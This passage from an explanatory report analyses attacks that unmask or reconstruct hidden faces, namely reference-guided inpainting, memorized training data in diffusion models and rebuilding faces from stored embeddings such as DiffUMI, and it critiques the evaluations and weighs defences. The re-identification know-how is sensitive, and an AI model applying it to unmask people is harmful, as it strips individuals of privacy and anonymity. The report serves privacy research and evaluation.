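| Latent diffusion inpainting | none | 0.326 | 8.79 | 0.312 | 17.50 |
| PVA | five | 0.736 | 8.16 | 0.638 | 18.10 |
| ReSem-Face | five | 0.766 | 7.90 | 0.672 | 16.85 |

The references more than doubled the identity score but barely changed the realism, because the model without references was already good at drawing faces and lacked only information about this person's face. Ten raters also saw the difference in identity, giving ReSem-Face 4.35 out of 5 and the model without references 1.45.

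Ding and colleagues average their results over masks that covered the lower face, the eyes and brows, the whole face or random regions. They report an identity score for a single mask type only in a test that covered the whole face and also used a prompt to change the person's appearance. ReSem-Face scored 0.656 in that test, but the requested changes probably lowered the score, so it doesn't show how much harder a fully covered face is to reconstruct.

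An attacker with an embedding of the person's face doesn't need photographs. Santos and colleagues condition their system, ID-ControlNet, on the embedding alone. A small trainable network expands the embedding into maps that guide a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as it fills in the masked area. On 960 masked celebrity pictures, ID-ControlNet raised the CosFace score from 0.385 to 0.611. On a second set, in which a rectangle covered only the eyes, the ArcFace score rose from 0.62 to 0.78.

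### A test that supplies the answer

Santos and colleagues computed each embedding from the unmasked version of the test picture itself. Their training penalises the distance between the embedding of the drawn face and the one the model received:

L = 1 − cos(e_drawn, e_given)

The test score is cos(e_drawn, e_original). In this test, e_given and e_original are the same embedding, so on the eye masks, where ArcFace supplied both, the score is 1 − L. The system is scored against an embedding it was given, so the score of 0.78 measures how faithfully the model can turn an embedding back into part of a face.

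ReSem-Face has a fairer test, because its references are separate photographs and a different network scores the results. But it still receives five pictures of the right person, chosen by someone who knew the person's identity. A high score shows that the system can reproduce a face faithfully, and neither system has to work out who the masked person is.

Santos and colleagues also showed what happens when the attacker chooses the wrong embedding. They used pictures of three celebrities with the eyes covered and completed each picture three times, once with each celebrity's embedding. The same masked picture could produce substantially different faces depending on the embedding. The right embedding gave the closest match to the original, but an attacker doesn't have the original to compare against.

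The point can be put in terms of information. Let P be the hidden person, M the masked input and R the reference images. Then

I(P; M, R) = I(P; M) + I(P; R | M)

The last term is the information the references add about who is hidden, beyond what the attacker can learn from the masked input. It is zero if the attacker chose the references by guessing from that input alone. It can be above zero if the attacker had a good reason to pick this person, such as a reliable tip, but then the information came from the tip, and reconstructing the face adds nothing to it.

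Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that the masked person is Anna, and gives a model five photographs of her. The drawn face matches Anna 95% of the time if she is behind the mask, and 90% of the time if someone else is, because the model is copying her photographs in both cases. A match then raises the chance that it is Anna from 10% to only 10.5%:

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105

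The investigator could instead use software to compare the visible eyes and forehead with Anna's photographs. If the software accepts the right person 95% of the time and a stranger 1% of the time, a match raises the chance that the masked person is Anna to about 91%. The drawn face looks like much stronger evidence, though, because it seems to show Anna without the mask.

Santos and colleagues list law enforcement and surveillance analysis among the fields where identity-preserving inpainting matters most. The technique is much better suited to a family repairing a damaged portrait of a known relative, because when the identity is in dispute, the choice of reference picture determines what the result will show.

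### What a short list gives an attacker

References are very useful to an attacker who compares them with the visible part of the face. In the earlier example, the visible eyes, brows and hair fitted 1,000 people in a million, so naming the person was hopeless. Now suppose the attacker knows that the person is one of 20 colleagues and has a photograph of each. The visible features fit one stranger in 1,000, so the chance that any of the other 19 also fits is

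1 − 0.999^19 ≈ 1.9%

The photograph that hid someone among a million people identifies them among 20.

The list may not include the right person. If there is an even chance that it does, and exactly one of the 20 colleagues fits, that colleague is still about 98% likely to be the right person. This assumes that the software always accepts the right person and that the others on the list are no more alike than strangers, which is false for siblings and for groups that share a uniform or a haircut. A larger mask makes the attack much weaker. If only hair and ears are showing, and they fit one person in 50, there is about a 32% chance that at least one of the other 19 fits too.

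Reference-guided inpainting doesn't help an attacker choose between the candidates. Given one masked input and photographs of 20 people, it could produce 20 convincing pictures, each showing a different colleague without the mask. Choosing the picture that blends best with the visible eyes is an indirect way of comparing the eyes, and an editor that redraws them may make a wrong candidate fit better, so the comparison should use the original masked file. Revelio's search correctly picks a name before it trains on that person's photographs to improve the likeness.

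### Training data as a hidden reference

An attacker may be using other pictures of the person without knowing it, because a model can retain the faces of people who appeared often in its training data.

The clearest recent evidence comes from prompts that name people. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) collected the names and photographs of 1,269 public figures with Wikipedia entries, from the very famous to the obscure. They had four downloadable image models draw each person from the name alone, and used ArcFace to score how closely the results resembled the real photograph. Likeness rose with fame, measured by page views, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model. The two versions of Stable Diffusion XL had retained more faces than the two versions of Flux, a newer family of models. For the comedian and actor Casey Wilson, the Stable Diffusion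 models scored above 0.37 and the Flux models below 0.07.

For obscure names, the models invented faces. Alper and colleagues showed this by making up a similar name for each real one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster, and training a simple classifier to tell real names from altered ones by the pictures they produced. The classifier relied partly on how much the four pictures of one name resembled one another, since a face the model has retained tends to come out the same each time. Its score is how often it ranks a real name above an altered one, and guessing would score 0.5. For the better-known half of the people, it scored 0.95 on the base version of Stable Diffusion XL. For the least-known tenth, it scored between 0.41 and 0.56 across the four models, which is about the same as guessing.

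The models in that study started from a name, but an attacker with a masked photograph often doesn't have one. Two older experiments tested whether the visible part of a picture can be enough without a name.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, ran the more controlled experiment. They hid the left half of 100 small pictures of everyday subjects such as birds and cats, and used RePaint's method to complete each picture 5,000 times. Some of their models had trained on the picture and some hadn't. To choose the ten most promising completions, they divided the model's error on each one by the error of a second model that hadn't trained on the picture. The chosen completions were substantially closer to the original when the picture had been in the training data. In the examples they show, the best completion resembled the original only when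 the model had trained on it.

Picking out the right completion matters as much as the model having memorized the picture. An attacker who generates 1,000 different chins normally can't tell which is right, but if one model denoises a completion with unusually low error, that completion was probably in its training data. The experiment, however, required models that the researchers had trained themselves, on only 50,000 pictures. Outsiders can't repeat it on a commercial editor, because they have neither its internal error figures nor its list of training images.

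In *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024) took 10,000 random images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and used software to mask whole faces or large objects. They then filled the gaps with the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion XL. Some results matched the originals almost pixel for pixel, including features that nobody could have predicted from the surroundings. The attack didn't seem to work without the original captions. The model's developer hasn't disclosed the training data, so Daras and colleagues inferred from the matches that the pictures had been in it. Their main text doesn't give the share of pictures that were reproduced.

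Two newer papers help explain why the caption matters. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) traces the copying to guidance, the step that exaggerates the difference between the model's prediction with a prompt and its prediction without one. For a memorized picture, the prediction with the prompt already points to that picture at the start, while the prediction without it is close to an average of all pictures, so exaggerating the difference pushes the result towards a copy. Without a caption, there is no difference to exaggerate. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) links near-verbatim copies to particular "trigger" words in the prompt and reduces copying by steering the model away from them.

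Most training pictures probably leave a much fainter trace in the model. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) reports that existing tests for whether a picture was in the training data are much less accurate for pictures that appeared less often in training. Carlini and colleagues found that many of the pictures they could extract easily had more than 100 duplicates in the training set. Someone's few holiday photographs online are therefore probably much harder to extract than an official portrait that appears on thousands of pages.

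This matters for any test on well-known people, including the senators. The editors may have trained on their portraits, and possibly on the same news photographs used in the test. But Cooper and Farid's request to the editors didn't include a name, so the evidence from named prompts doesn't directly apply. An editor would have had to link the visible eyes, or perhaps a familiar setting, to a face retained from training.

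Researchers could check this fairly easily. They could ask each editor to draw every senator from the name alone, score the results, and see whether the senators it draws well are also the ones it "unmasks" well. They could also repeat the test on volunteers whose photographs have never been online. Scores from celebrities and senators are probably too high for private people, but nobody will know by how much until someone runs these tests.

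### When the service already holds an embedding

A company may have a record of a customer's face from before the customer started masking. For instance, it might have run a selfie check when the person opened the account and kept only the embedding. Companies have often treated embeddings as safe to store because they look like meaningless numbers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffUMI*, rebuild a face from the embedding z alone. They use an ordinary diffusion model G that draws random faces, and first generate 1,000 of them, keeping the starting noise for each. They then pick the three faces whose embeddings are closest to z and adjust the starting noise x by small amounts δ to maximise

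cos( F(G(x + δ)), z )

where F is the recognition network that produced the embedding. The program stops once the score is as high as any between two real photographs, because pushing further tends to exploit quirks of the network. The main version of the attack needs access to the inside of F, which a company running its own recogniser would have.

Wang and colleagues compared each rebuilt face with photographs of the same person other than the one that had produced the embedding. Depending on the network and the photographs, between 74.5% and 94.7% matched, averaged over four recognisers. One of the four was always the network under attack, which inflates the average. Without it, the range is about 66% to 93%. The match thresholds were also lenient (0.23 for ArcFace), so fewer faces would match at the stricter thresholds suited to a large search.

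People recognised the faces too. Ten participants saw faces rebuilt from PartialFace, a recognition system designed to resist this kind of attack. They picked the right person from three options about 80% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, even though the researchers had deliberately included similar-looking people.

A faster method trains one small network to translate embeddings from the target system into the kind that an existing face generator accepts. After training, generating each face takes under three seconds. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* reports that, for six target systems, an average of 67.6% to 84.4% of the generated faces passed as the right person on four other recognisers, at a false match rate of 1%. The method could still recover the general structure of the face when half of each embedding was missing.

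PRIVATEEDIT would do little for a customer whose face embedding the company already holds. Tamboli and colleagues want users to be "in control of how and when their identity is exposed", but masking a new upload doesn't remove an old embedding. The company can link the upload to the embedding through the customer's account, without looking at the picture, and reconstruct the face from the embedding. The mask still keeps the company from getting a photograph of the person's current expression and appearance.

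Protecting the stored embeddings can work better. The 2026 study also attacked embeddings protected by three methods. With SlerpFace, which rotates each embedding towards random noise, the attack's success rate fell to between 8% and 15% on three of the four recognisers, but stayed at 79% on the fourth. MLP-Hash, which scrambles embeddings with a random network meant to differ for each user, was much less effective, and the attack succeeded 55% to 82% of the time. However, the researchers had used the same random network for everyone, which removed the secret that the method depends on.
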